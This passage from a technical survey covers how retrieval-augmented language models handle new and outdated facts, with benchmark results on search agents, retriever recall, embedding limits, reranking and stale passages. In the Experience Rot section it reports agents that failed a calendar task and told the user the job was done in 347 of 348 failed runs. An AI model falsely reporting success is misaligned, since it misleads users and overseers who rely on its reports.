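| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

Some of the few correct answers without search were informed guesses. Asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models inferred that it was probably the CIA. A model's prior knowledge is a poor guide to how well it does with search. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the lowest scores without search and the highest with it. Qwen3 8B, which has only eight billion weights, beat the far larger Kimi K2, partly because Kimi K2 wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of the questions. The search software also affects the results. GPT-5.2 reached 90% with OpenAI's search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

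LiveNewsBench uses only questions whose answers won't change, so it covers new facts but not replaced ones. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer test limited to finance, consists mostly of questions about replaced facts. Each question, such as one about a company's latest disclosed return on equity, comes with a small program that looks up the answer in a professional financial database. The program runs again every day to update the correct answer. Over three consecutive days, 70% of the answers changed, and most saved answers would have been wrong within a single day. No schedule of weight updates could keep pace with that. Six current models with ordinary web search answered 70.9% to 76.7% of the questions correctly. This setting is harder than answering from a single press release because web searches return old values alongside new ones, and figures for different reporting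 periods.

### Four conditions

Taken together, these tests suggest that updating the passages is enough when four conditions hold:

1. Someone has written the fact down, and the text is in the index.
2. The question leads the retriever to that text.
3. The reader can apply what the text contains.
4. The system searches in the first place.

Updating the passage collection is enough only if the collection then contains the answer. This rules out Daily Oracle's forecasting questions and any system with an old index. When Kasai and colleagues gave GPT-3 passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of fresh news, its exact match score was 13.3%, slightly worse than the 15.3% it scored with no passages. When the retrieved articles didn't contain the right answer, GPT-3 also tended to give an outdated one instead of saying that the answer was missing.

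Existing text can also be incomplete. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built small online services, including a calendar and a task list, for AI agents (models that work through a task by calling software tools) to use. Some of the documentation left out details. For instance, it said that a task's priority is a number from 1 to 4 but not which end is the highest. Agents given only this documentation completed 63% of the tasks, succeeding when they guessed correctly. Agents given full documentation completed 88% to 100%.

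Whether a question leads to the relevant text depends mostly on retrieval quality, which limits the accuracy of every later step. In a six-week sample, Kasai and colleagues traced 34% of GPT-3's answers to a retrieval error and 13% to a reading error. The search can also return the wrong kind of text. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes an agent that needed the source code of a weather-data service. The search engine returned a help page for users, and the agent wrote its code from the most literal reading of that page without noticing that the page wasn't enough.

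### Applying the passage: changed software libraries

Repeating a name from a press release is easy. Given the gold passage, the stale reader in StreamingQA came within 0.05 of human F1 on the generated questions. Using a new fact to do something is harder. Programmers, for example, build on libraries of ready-made functions, which the libraries' developers keep renaming, altering and removing, so a model that learned the old version writes code that no longer works.

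Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such changes from eight Python libraries, all released after December 2023. Developers had withdrawn a function and recommended another in 45 cases, modified one in 128, and added one in 97. For example, SciPy dropped its "histogram" function and referred users to NumPy's. The researchers gave eleven models a note describing each change and asked for a short working example.

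With only the note, 74.6% of the examples at least partly adopted the change, and 42.6% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.4%, so a third still failed with the correct text in the prompt. Prompting a model to think the task through first or check its own code afterwards raised the share that ran by another 11 points.

Outdated knowledge is only part of the explanation. Among the examples that ignored the change, 16.4% used the old function, while 42.1% left the new one out. Among those that adopted the change but crashed, the most common fault was a wrong parameter. These errors seem to reflect weak programming ability as much as outdated knowledge, and the eleven models, which include CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, are well behind those of late 2026.

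Changing the weights may still help at this point by teaching the model to use the passages it is given, rather than new facts. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) combined documentation for unfamiliar library functions with fine-tuning. The documentation supplied current information about the functions, and fine-tuning made the models better at choosing and applying the relevant parts. For functions that had not appeared in the fine-tuning, the training helped mainly when the prompt also contained their documentation. Because the models learned how to use documentation, the training stays useful after the next release.

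Reader models also have trouble when a fact changes many times. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, fed 14 models long texts, such as novels, one piece at a time and repeated the same questions after each piece. The correct answer changed 4.7 times on average. Giving the models the 30 most relevant pieces instead of all the text so far improved accuracy by 0.4 points on the questions whose answers changed least often and lowered it by 0.8 points on those that changed most often. Retrieval finds pieces that mention the subject, but the model needs the whole sequence to put them in order and work out the current state.

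### Starting a search

The last condition matters whenever the model chooses whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from November 2025, which was after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those 39 correctly, so the search tool and the reader both worked. It didn't search on the other 152, and on 90 of those it chose the option "not enough information".

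Whether a model searches depends partly on how the user words the question. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". The researchers scored each model by the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it wrongly didn't search. The two models that searched most scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. "Who runs Norvane?" contains no such cue. These figures may not carry over to other products, because the study was small, with one run per question, and some of the models had instructions to search only for current or obscure facts.

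Xu and colleagues found that agents rarely search for current documentation after they have used a service successfully. In their calendar service, an agent first scheduled an event using a field called "attendees" for the people invited. The researchers then renamed the field "guests" without announcing the change and asked the agent to schedule a second event. The agent could find the current documentation with one search. Agents that had never used the service searched every time they needed the field names, but agents with an earlier success did so in at most 6% of runs. They reused the old field, and the service accepted the request but ignored that field, so the calendar stored an event with nobody invited. Across the changes with complete documentation, experienced agents succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, compared with 88% to 100% for newcomers. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent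 told the user that the job was done.

The outdated information here was in the agent's conversation, not its weights, so this doesn't test parametric knowledge. But the weakness is the same, because remembering an answer that once worked keeps the agent from running the search that would correct it. Code assistants make a similar mistake with outdated knowledge in their weights. Ashik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models writing code for eight Python libraries used withdrawn functions 25% to 38% of the time.

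Xu and colleagues tried several remedies. Announcing that the service had been updated barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation worked only when it was right next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. Having the agent check the stored result after each change worked, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

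## How retrieval quality limits the answers

A reader can't use a passage that never reaches it, so the retriever limits what an open-book system can answer. Let r be the share of questions for which the reader receives a passage holding the answer. The system's accuracy is then

accuracy = r × (accuracy when the answer is retrieved) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is not)

A reader model's accuracy when it has a passage containing the answer mostly measures how well it reads, while its accuracy without one reflects what it remembers or can guess. Liška and colleagues reached 57% recall@20 on recent questions. At that recall, a reader that is right 80% of the time with the passage and 10% without it would answer about 50% of the questions correctly.

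| r | Accuracy with the passage | Accuracy without it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

Even a perfect reader would get 39 of 100 questions wrong with the first retriever. The old reader does better than that if r rises to 0.9. In this example, each extra point of r adds 0.7 points of accuracy (0.8 minus 0.1), while each extra point of reader accuracy adds only r points, here 0.57. A one-point improvement in the retriever therefore adds more accuracy until r passes 0.7, and a one-point improvement in the reader adds more after that. The formula assumes that the 0.8 and 0.1 stay the same when r changes, but they may not, since the questions that a better retriever newly covers could be harder to read.

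Accuracy is lower on questions that need two separately retrieved facts. To say where Norvane's chief executive worked before, the reader needs both the press release and a profile of Lee. If the retriever finds each with probability 0.57, independently of the other, it finds both only 32% of the time. Overall accuracy drops to 0.33, and a perfect reader would reach only 0.39. In practice the two retrievals are not independent, and a system that searches only once may have almost no chance of finding the profile.

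### A collection with every supporting document marked

Measuring r on the live web is difficult because nobody knows which pages hold the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For 830 of them, 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours confirming which documents support the answer, an average of 6.1 documents per question. Most of the other documents are distractors that came up in Google searches for parts of the questions. An AI model can search any number of times, and each search shows it the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents.

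OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when the researchers gave it all the supporting documents. When it had to search, it answered 35.4% with an embedding retriever and 14.6% with BM25. It found 36.9% of the supporting documents with the embedding retriever and 16.4% with BM25, counting all its searches. Multiplying these recall figures by 0.935 gives expected accuracies of 34.5% and 15.4%, close to the measured ones. The match is partly luck, because recall here counts documents instead of questions and the calculation assumes that the model never succeeds without the supporting documents. Still, the match suggests that nearly all of GPT-4.1's errors came from searching.

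Much stronger models show the same pattern. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted 423 questions from four existing tests to ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents assembled for pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 79% of the questions correctly from memory and 92% with search. When given the supporting documents, it correctly answered 32 of the 34 questions it had missed with search. The questions are about older facts, which helps explain the high score from memory. Accuracy without a passage would be much lower for facts that postdate the weights.

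### Whether the model searches

When the model decides for itself whether to search, the reader gets the answer for only s × r of the questions, where s is the share of questions on which the model searches and r is the share of those searches in which the retriever succeeds. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the news questions. At that rate, it would reach an accuracy of only 0.23 in the example above, even with an r of 0.9.

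Telling a model to search doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues told every model to use the search tool, but Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged 0.9 searches per question, while GPT-5 and o3 averaged more than 20. Qwen3-32B answered 10.4% of the questions correctly with the best retriever and 83.3% when given the supporting documents, so it was much better at using documents than at finding them. Letting a model reason for longer makes it search more. At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b searched 1.9 times per question and answered 13.4% correctly. At the highest setting, it searched 23.9 times and answered 34.6% correctly.

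A model can also search often and still depend on its memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports experiments on this. In one, models answered BrowseComp questions without tools. The best, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5%, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. In another, the researchers removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left the distractors, so that searching could not help.

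| Model | No tools | Search with only distractors |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with a useless search tool than with none. Some of the drop may come from models declining to give an answer they could not confirm, which is reasonable but scores zero. In the formula, a model's closed-book score therefore overstates its accuracy when retrieval fails, because the wrong passages can lead it to abandon an answer it remembered correctly.

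The third experiment traced the source of each search query. More than half of the queries, and over 60% in later rounds, contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. If asked about Norvane, a model that works this way might search for "Ito Norvane chief executive" and get back old pages that name Ito as chief executive.

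The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. People needed about the same effort for both tests, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. High scores on older questions therefore overstate how well a search agent will find recent facts, and finding recent facts is the main reason to give it a search tool.

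### When the retriever misses the passage

Similar names confuse retrievers, as shown by the lower recall@1 for frequently mentioned names in StreamingQA. Questions that leave out the linking name are harder for them. BrowseComp questions give several clues about a person or thing without naming it. Chen and colleagues measured how many supporting documents a retriever finds when the full question is its only query.

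| Retriever | Top 5 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 embeddings, 0.6 billion weights | 6.2% | 26.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 embeddings, 8 billion weights | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

Larger encoders are better at retrieval, but even the largest ranks fewer than one in six of the supporting documents in the top five. BM25 does badly because the documents share few distinctive words with the clues.

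Sometimes the retriever finds the right document but the reader doesn't receive the part containing the answer. For 13.5% of the questions, cutting documents to 512 tokens removed the answer from every document that contained it. A tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, although the model used it fewer than two times per question.

Adding documents to an index can also push the right passage down the ranking. Chen and colleagues added general web pages to their collection until it had 9.8 million documents. The recall@5 of the largest Qwen3 retriever fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, and the accuracy of Qwen3-32B using that retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. Part of the drop in recall is an artifact, because nobody checked whether the new pages also contained answers, but the drop in accuracy is not. BM25 improved slightly, probably because a larger collection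 gives better estimates of which words are rare. An index updated only by adding pages will therefore probably need a better retriever over time.

### A proved limit on single embeddings

Better training can fix many retrieval errors, but some result from using a single embedding per passage. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits which groups of passages a retriever can rank highest.

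Suppose that a collection has n passages, and that for every possible group of k passages there should be some question that ranks exactly those k above all the others. The lowest score inside the group must beat the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. All embeddings have length 1. The proof then has four steps:

1. Take two different groups of the same size. Each contains a passage that the other lacks, so the questions for the two groups must rank those two passages in opposite orders.
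2. Given the required margin, this is possible only if the two question embeddings are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the question embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the small balls fit inside the large one.

There are C(n, k) possible groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n, and each group needs its own ball. This gives

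C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and 10 million passages, the bound requires at least 14 numbers per embedding for groups of 2, 521 for groups of 100, and 4,257 for groups of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers.

This is a minimum, and real requirements are higher. Weller and colleagues also optimized embeddings directly on the test, without having to compute them from text as a real encoder must. They increased the number of passages until the embeddings could no longer represent every pair of passages as the top two results. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that this happens at 1.7 million passages for embeddings of 768 numbers and at 250 million for embeddings of 4,096. The StreamingQA index has 47.6 million passages with embeddings of 768 numbers, so by this estimate some pairs of its passages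 could not be the top two results for any question.

How much this limit matters depends on what users ask. The proof covers all possible groups, but users ask about only a tiny fraction of them, and the proof doesn't identify which groups fail. The limit hardly affects a question like "Who runs Norvane?", which one passage can answer. It matters more for requests that combine unrelated conditions, such as a list of companies that have replaced both their chief executive and their auditor this year.

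To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct documents. This task, LIMIT, is trivial for a person. The best embedding models had a recall@100 below 20%, while BM25 was nearly perfect. On a version with only 46 documents, no embedding model ranked both correct documents first in more than 60% of cases. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes when given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt.

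These failures go beyond what the theorem predicts, because embeddings of only 12 freely adjusted numbers can represent the 46-document version, and the tested models' embeddings have 1,024 to 4,096. So the models' training is at fault as well as their embedding size. But training on similar examples only raised recall@10 from almost zero to 2.8%. BM25 isn't a general solution either. When the researchers replaced the liked items in the documents with synonyms, its score dropped by 89% and one Qwen3 embedding model's dropped by 39%.

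One way around the limit is to keep an embedding for every token instead of one for the whole passage. The retriever finds the closest passage token for each question token and adds up these best matches. For the question words "Norvane" and "chief", the press release might score 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The canteen page also mentions Norvane but has nothing close to "chief", so it might score 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of ranking problems for which single embeddings must grow exponentially with problem size, while sets of several embeddings need only polynomial size. Models with several embeddings also consistently did better on a new test based on those problems. However, a passage of 1,000 tokens requires storing about 1,000 embeddings, so many systems use such a model only to rerank a shortlist.

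### Choosing how many passages to read

A larger k raises r, because the right passage is more likely to be among 50 results than among 5. It also adds distractors and lengthens the prompt, which can lower the reader's accuracy even when the right passage is there. For example, if going from 5 to 50 passages raises r from 0.57 to 0.70 but lowers the reader's accuracy with the passage from 0.80 to 0.65, overall accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

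In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) used a search tool that separates finding documents from showing them to the model. It stores up to 1,000 results per query and shows excerpts from the top five. The model can then page through the stored ranking or open a document. With GPT-5.4 on BrowseComp-Plus, storing 1,000 results instead of 5 raised the share of supporting documents that the searches found from 70.5% to 95.8%. The share whose excerpts the model saw peaked at 74.7% with 50 results. Storing more than that added documents that the model never saw.

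GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in the same study, retrieved 94.7% of the supporting documents in its searches, saw excerpts from 73.6% of the supporting documents, and opened or cited 58.9%. It answered 83.1% of the questions correctly. For this model, r depends more on which results it selects than on the search engine. Accuracy can exceed the share of documents opened because an excerpt is often enough and not every supporting document is necessary.

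Several researchers have found that models overlook evidence in the middle of a long prompt more often than evidence near either end. A reranker helps because it can move the best passages to the top and allow the prompt to include fewer passages overall.

### Sufficient context

When an answer is wrong, it isn't always obvious whether the retriever or the reader caused the error. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the passages is a rough guide, but the words can appear in an unrelated sentence. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a better criterion in *Sufficient Context*. They call passages sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in them. A wrong answer is attributed to the retriever if the passages were insufficient, and is usually a reading error otherwise.

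The definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true. For "Who runs Norvane?", last year's page about Ito counts as sufficient on its own. If the passages include both that page and the press release, without dates, they contradict each other and are insufficient. Adding dates makes them sufficient. A program can apply the definition while the system is running, because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

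Joren and colleagues labeled the questions in three sets by whether the accompanying passages were sufficient to answer them, then compared the answers of four models. In MuSiQue, the multi-hop set, 55.4% of questions came with insufficient passages, even though the passages are part of the test. When the models made errors with sufficient passages, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The strongest models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues think most of these correct answers came from what the models learned in pretraining. Others were answers to yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time, or relied on passages that supplied one missing step of the reasoning.

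The same study found that models decline fewer questions when they are given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. This is a serious problem for recent facts, because a model that would decline a question about Norvane's latest appointment may name someone when given three loosely related pages. Declining every question with insufficient passages would lose many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate and declined the questions with the worst combined score. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%.

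These models date from 2024, and newer ones may read better. On ClimbMix, nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures disappeared once it had the evidence, which suggests that the strongest models now rarely make reading errors on questions of this type.

### Changing only the retriever

The most direct way to measure the retriever's effect is to change only the retriever. Chen and colleagues did this on BrowseComp-Plus, using the same models, prompts and documents each time.

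| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embeddings | Searches, BM25 | Searches, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every model improved with the better retriever, most by 10 to 20 points, and most needed one or two fewer searches. The models didn't change, so the gains came from the passages alone. But the retriever isn't the only limit. In the same table, GPT-5 with the worse retriever beat Claude Opus 4 with the better one by almost 20 points, mainly because it searched about twice as often and found more.

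Hsu and colleagues doubted that BM25's low scores were fair. Two settings in its formula control how much repeating a word raises a document's score and how strongly that score is corrected for the document's length. The usual values suit short passages, but documents in this collection average more than 5,000 words. On a sample of 100 questions with GPT-5.4, new settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. On all 830 questions, GPT-5 with tuned BM25 and the new search tool reached 74.6%. In the older runs, regraded with the same judge, GPT-5 had reached 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with embeddings.

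This result looks stronger than it is because the researchers chose the settings on questions from the same test, and because they changed the tool and the depth of search along with the ranking. It still shows that a badly configured retriever can reduce accuracy as much as a weak one. It also suggests that a capable model can make up for the main weakness of word matching, presumably by trying several wordings.

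### What more searching and reranking add

Searching repeatedly raises r. A single search with the full question returned 14.5% of the supporting documents in its top five results. GPT-5 found 79% of them over about 22 searches with the same retriever.

However, the number of searches is a poor predictor of accuracy across models. In Hsu and colleagues' system, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 31.8 searches and answered 54.8% of the questions, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.5 and answered 83.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 6.8 and answered 69.8%. Opus's typical mistake was to settle on a wrong candidate and keep searching for more about it, whereas GPT-5.5 more often dropped the candidate and returned to the clues in the question. Raising the time limit from five minutes to an hour per question only increased GPT-5.4's tool calls from 23.1 to 27.1 and its accuracy from 82% to 83%.

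Reranking brings a larger gain for less computation. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) had gpt-oss-120b search BrowseComp-Plus at three levels of reasoning effort. In some runs, a second copy of the model reordered the top 50 results of each search, and the first copy then saw the best five. The times below are total running time divided by the number of questions, with many questions running at once.

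| Reasoning effort | Reranking | Accuracy | Searches | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 28.2% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Low | Top 50 | 42.7% | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Medium | None | 40.4% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| Medium | Top 50 | 58.0% | 10.2 | 60.0 |
| High | None | 51.2% | 26.4 | 184.7 |
| High | Top 50 | 63.4% | 23.1 | 150.7 |

Medium effort with reranking outperformed high effort without it and took a third of the time. At high effort, reranking also saved time because the model needed fewer searches. A much smaller reranker, with 0.6 billion weights, raised gpt-oss-20b from 41.4% to 52.9% at high effort, compared with 56.0% for the large reranker. But a reranker can only reorder what the first search found, so reranking the top 10 results left recall@10 at 20.8%. Only a longer shortlist raised it, to 34.4% with 50 candidates.

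Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, combined these ideas. Their system retrieves 300 passages, reranks them with one embedding per token, and uses the same token scores to pick out the most relevant snippet of each of the best ten. The model receives only the snippets. It can ask for the text around one, and the system leaves out snippets it has already shown. With a 30-billion-weight model trained for research tasks, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose step by step:

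| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search | 4.6% |
| Embedding search only | 62.6% |
| With reranking and snippets | 70.8% |
| With expansion and removal of repeats | 80.1% |

The last two steps together added 17.5 points without changing the model or the index. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the full system reached 94.9%, using 16.8 searches per question.

On that test, good retrieval has almost removed the limit, but the collection is small and the distractors come from searches about the same questions. Vuong and colleagues also ran 232 questions against six million Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.4 searched 41.7 times per question, found 57.9% of the supporting documents, down from 94.5% on the small collection, and answered 51.3% of the questions correctly. On 57 questions over the 553 million documents of ClimbMix, it answered 68.4% correctly with 27.2 searches per question. The questions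 differ between the tests, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the whole drop. The advantage over OpenResearcher, an earlier system that searches the same index, grew from 3.5 points on the smallest collection to 8.6 and then 12.3 on the larger ones. With careful retrieval, an organization with a few thousand documents can probably get close to the reader's limit, while a system that searches a web-sized collection still gets many questions wrong because it doesn't retrieve the documents the reader needs.

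## Outdated passages and conflicts with what the model remembers

Even when a retriever finds the press release about Lee, the system can still answer "Ito", because the retriever also returned last year's page or because the model learned the old name in training. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made with web search on 144 questions about fast-changing subjects. More of the errors arose after retrieval than during it. Typically the model answered correctly when given only the right pages but failed when given the other retrieved pages as well. By contrast, nearly all of GPT-4.1's errors on BrowseComp-Plus came from retrieval, probably because the benchmark's questions concern settled facts and few pages contradict the right ones.

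### A test built from edited Wikipedia pages

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how much an outdated passage hurts. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and extracted the changed facts in four steps:

1. A program split the old and new versions of each article into sentences and kept the pairs that differed, about 3.7 million in all.
2. Simple rules threw out pairs that differed only in spelling, a pronoun or a common rewording. This removed three quarters of them.
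3. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 pairs that people had labeled, threw out pairs in which the wording had changed but the fact had not. This removed 86% of the rest.
4. A larger model wrote a question that both sentences answer, along with the current answer and the outdated one. It then checked its own work and rewrote or dropped bad questions.

One question is about who holds the office of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June copy of the article and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. The full set has 96,124 questions, and its search engine covers both the old and new versions of the articles.

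A correct answer scores 1, "unsure" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so the overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model can score 50 by answering half the questions correctly and "unsure" to the rest, or by getting 75% right and 25% wrong. On a sample of 10,000 questions, with five retrieved passages each, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.7, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.0 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29.9. The prompt included today's date, the date of every document and an instruction to use the most current information.

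### One outdated passage beside the correct one

To test reading separately from searching, Ouyang and colleagues also chose the passages themselves. In the table below, every model gets one correct passage and two others. Those two are either both distractors, which are similar to the question but don't answer it, or one distractor and one outdated passage.

| Model | Score with two distractors | Score with an outdated passage | Wrong answers with two distractors | Wrong answers with an outdated passage |
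|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Every model lost more than 20 points, and GPT-4o lost 25 on a smaller sample. Increasing the number of distractors from two to six lowered the scores of the three models in the table by only 1 to 4 points. An outdated passage does more harm because it gives an outdated answer to the question. In HoH it is usually a version of the same article from about a month earlier, identical except for the fact at issue.

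The order of the passages mattered a great deal, and which order worked better depended on the model. The table gives scores for prompts that contained only the correct passage and the outdated one.

| Model | Newest passage first | Oldest passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 71.4 |

The *FreshLLMs* prompt lists search results from oldest to newest. This order would suit Qwen and GPT-4o but lower Llama 3.1 70B's score by 23 points, so developers need to test the order on the model they use.

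Hu and colleagues point out that nearly all the wrong documents in HoH are older than the right one, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest. The 2024 models failed even when shown the dates, but newer ones do better. In Hu and colleagues' own test, adding only outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 70.8% to 64.6%. In HoH, which uses different questions, the share of correct answers fell by 12 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by more than 20 for the two smaller models.

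### An outdated passage alone

The problem is worse if the index contains only the old page. Ouyang and colleagues compared models given no passages with models given an outdated passage and one distractor.

| Model | What it had to read | Correct | Unsure | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Nothing | 9.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% | −19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Outdated passage | 11.9% | 5.0% | 83.1% | −71.2 |
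| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 4.1% | 80.8% | 15.1% | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Outdated passage | 11.0% | 9.3% | 79.7% | −68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nothing | 0.7% | 97.2% | 2.1% | −1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Outdated passage | 8.2% | 20.6% | 71.2% | −63.0 |

Without a passage to read, the models mostly declined to answer. When given the outdated passage, they gave wrong answers instead. Accuracy alone would not show this, because the share of correct answers rose slightly.

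Better reading can't fully solve the problem. The date on last year's Norvane page shows when Ito was chief executive, but nothing on the page shows that the board has since appointed Lee. At best, the reader can weigh the page's age against how quickly such facts change. A year-old page is a fair guide to who runs a company but not to its share price. An outdated index can therefore do more harm than no index, at least with models that would otherwise decline to answer.

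### Dates, decayed ranking and deletion

Date stamps show the reader which of the two Norvane pages is newer, and models rely on them. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

The weakness of relying on page dates is that a page can contain facts older or newer than its date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) gives several examples from searches restricted to older pages. One page reported its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. The reverse can happen to Norvane if a business directory republishes its old profile of Ito with this week's date.

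Time-decayed ranking acts earlier, in the retriever. It lowers a document's relevance score as the document ages, so that old pages are less likely to reach the reader. HoH's search engine uses a Gaussian decay, which in its usual form multiplies the score by

e^(−t²/2σ²)

where t is the document's age and σ sets how fast old documents lose weight. Suppose σ is six months, the press release is one month old and there are three pages about Ito, each a year old. The press release keeps 99% of its score of 2.0, and each old page keeps 14% of its score of 1.0. In the weighted sum of Lewis and colleagues, three old pages without decay outvoted the press release, 0.50 for "Ito" to 0.45 for "Lee". With decay, "Lee" gets 0.63 and "Ito" 0.32.

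This decay makes facts that haven't changed harder to find. If the only page with the address of Norvane's head office is five years old, the decay reduces its score to practically zero. In HoH, the top five search results without decay included a current article for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. With decay, the figures were 70% and 50%. A stricter method that Ouyang and colleagues tested cut the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five from 55% to 6%, but it also cut the share with a correct passage from 73% to 32%. Ordinary embedding models and rerankers did not help distinguish old passages from new ones, and the better embedding model found more of both.

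Decay also promotes new pages that answer a slightly different question. If Norvane's Canadian subsidiary appoints a chief executive named Kim next week, that announcement will be newer than the press release about Lee and just as likely to contain the words "Norvane" and "chief executive". Hu and colleagues included pages of this type, which are often newer than the right page. GPT-5.4-mini scored 55.6% when given a mix of these and outdated pages, compared with 64.6% for outdated pages alone. The reader can't just choose the newest page here and has to notice that it concerns a different company.

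Deleting the old page removes the conflict between passages, but someone has to find every page that names Ito as chief executive, including the canteen page that mentions Ito opening the new kitchen. Deletion also leaves the system unable to answer who ran Norvane before Lee. A company that needs both current and past information can instead keep the page and add the date Ito left, which makes the outdated statement correct.

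### Old pages on the open web

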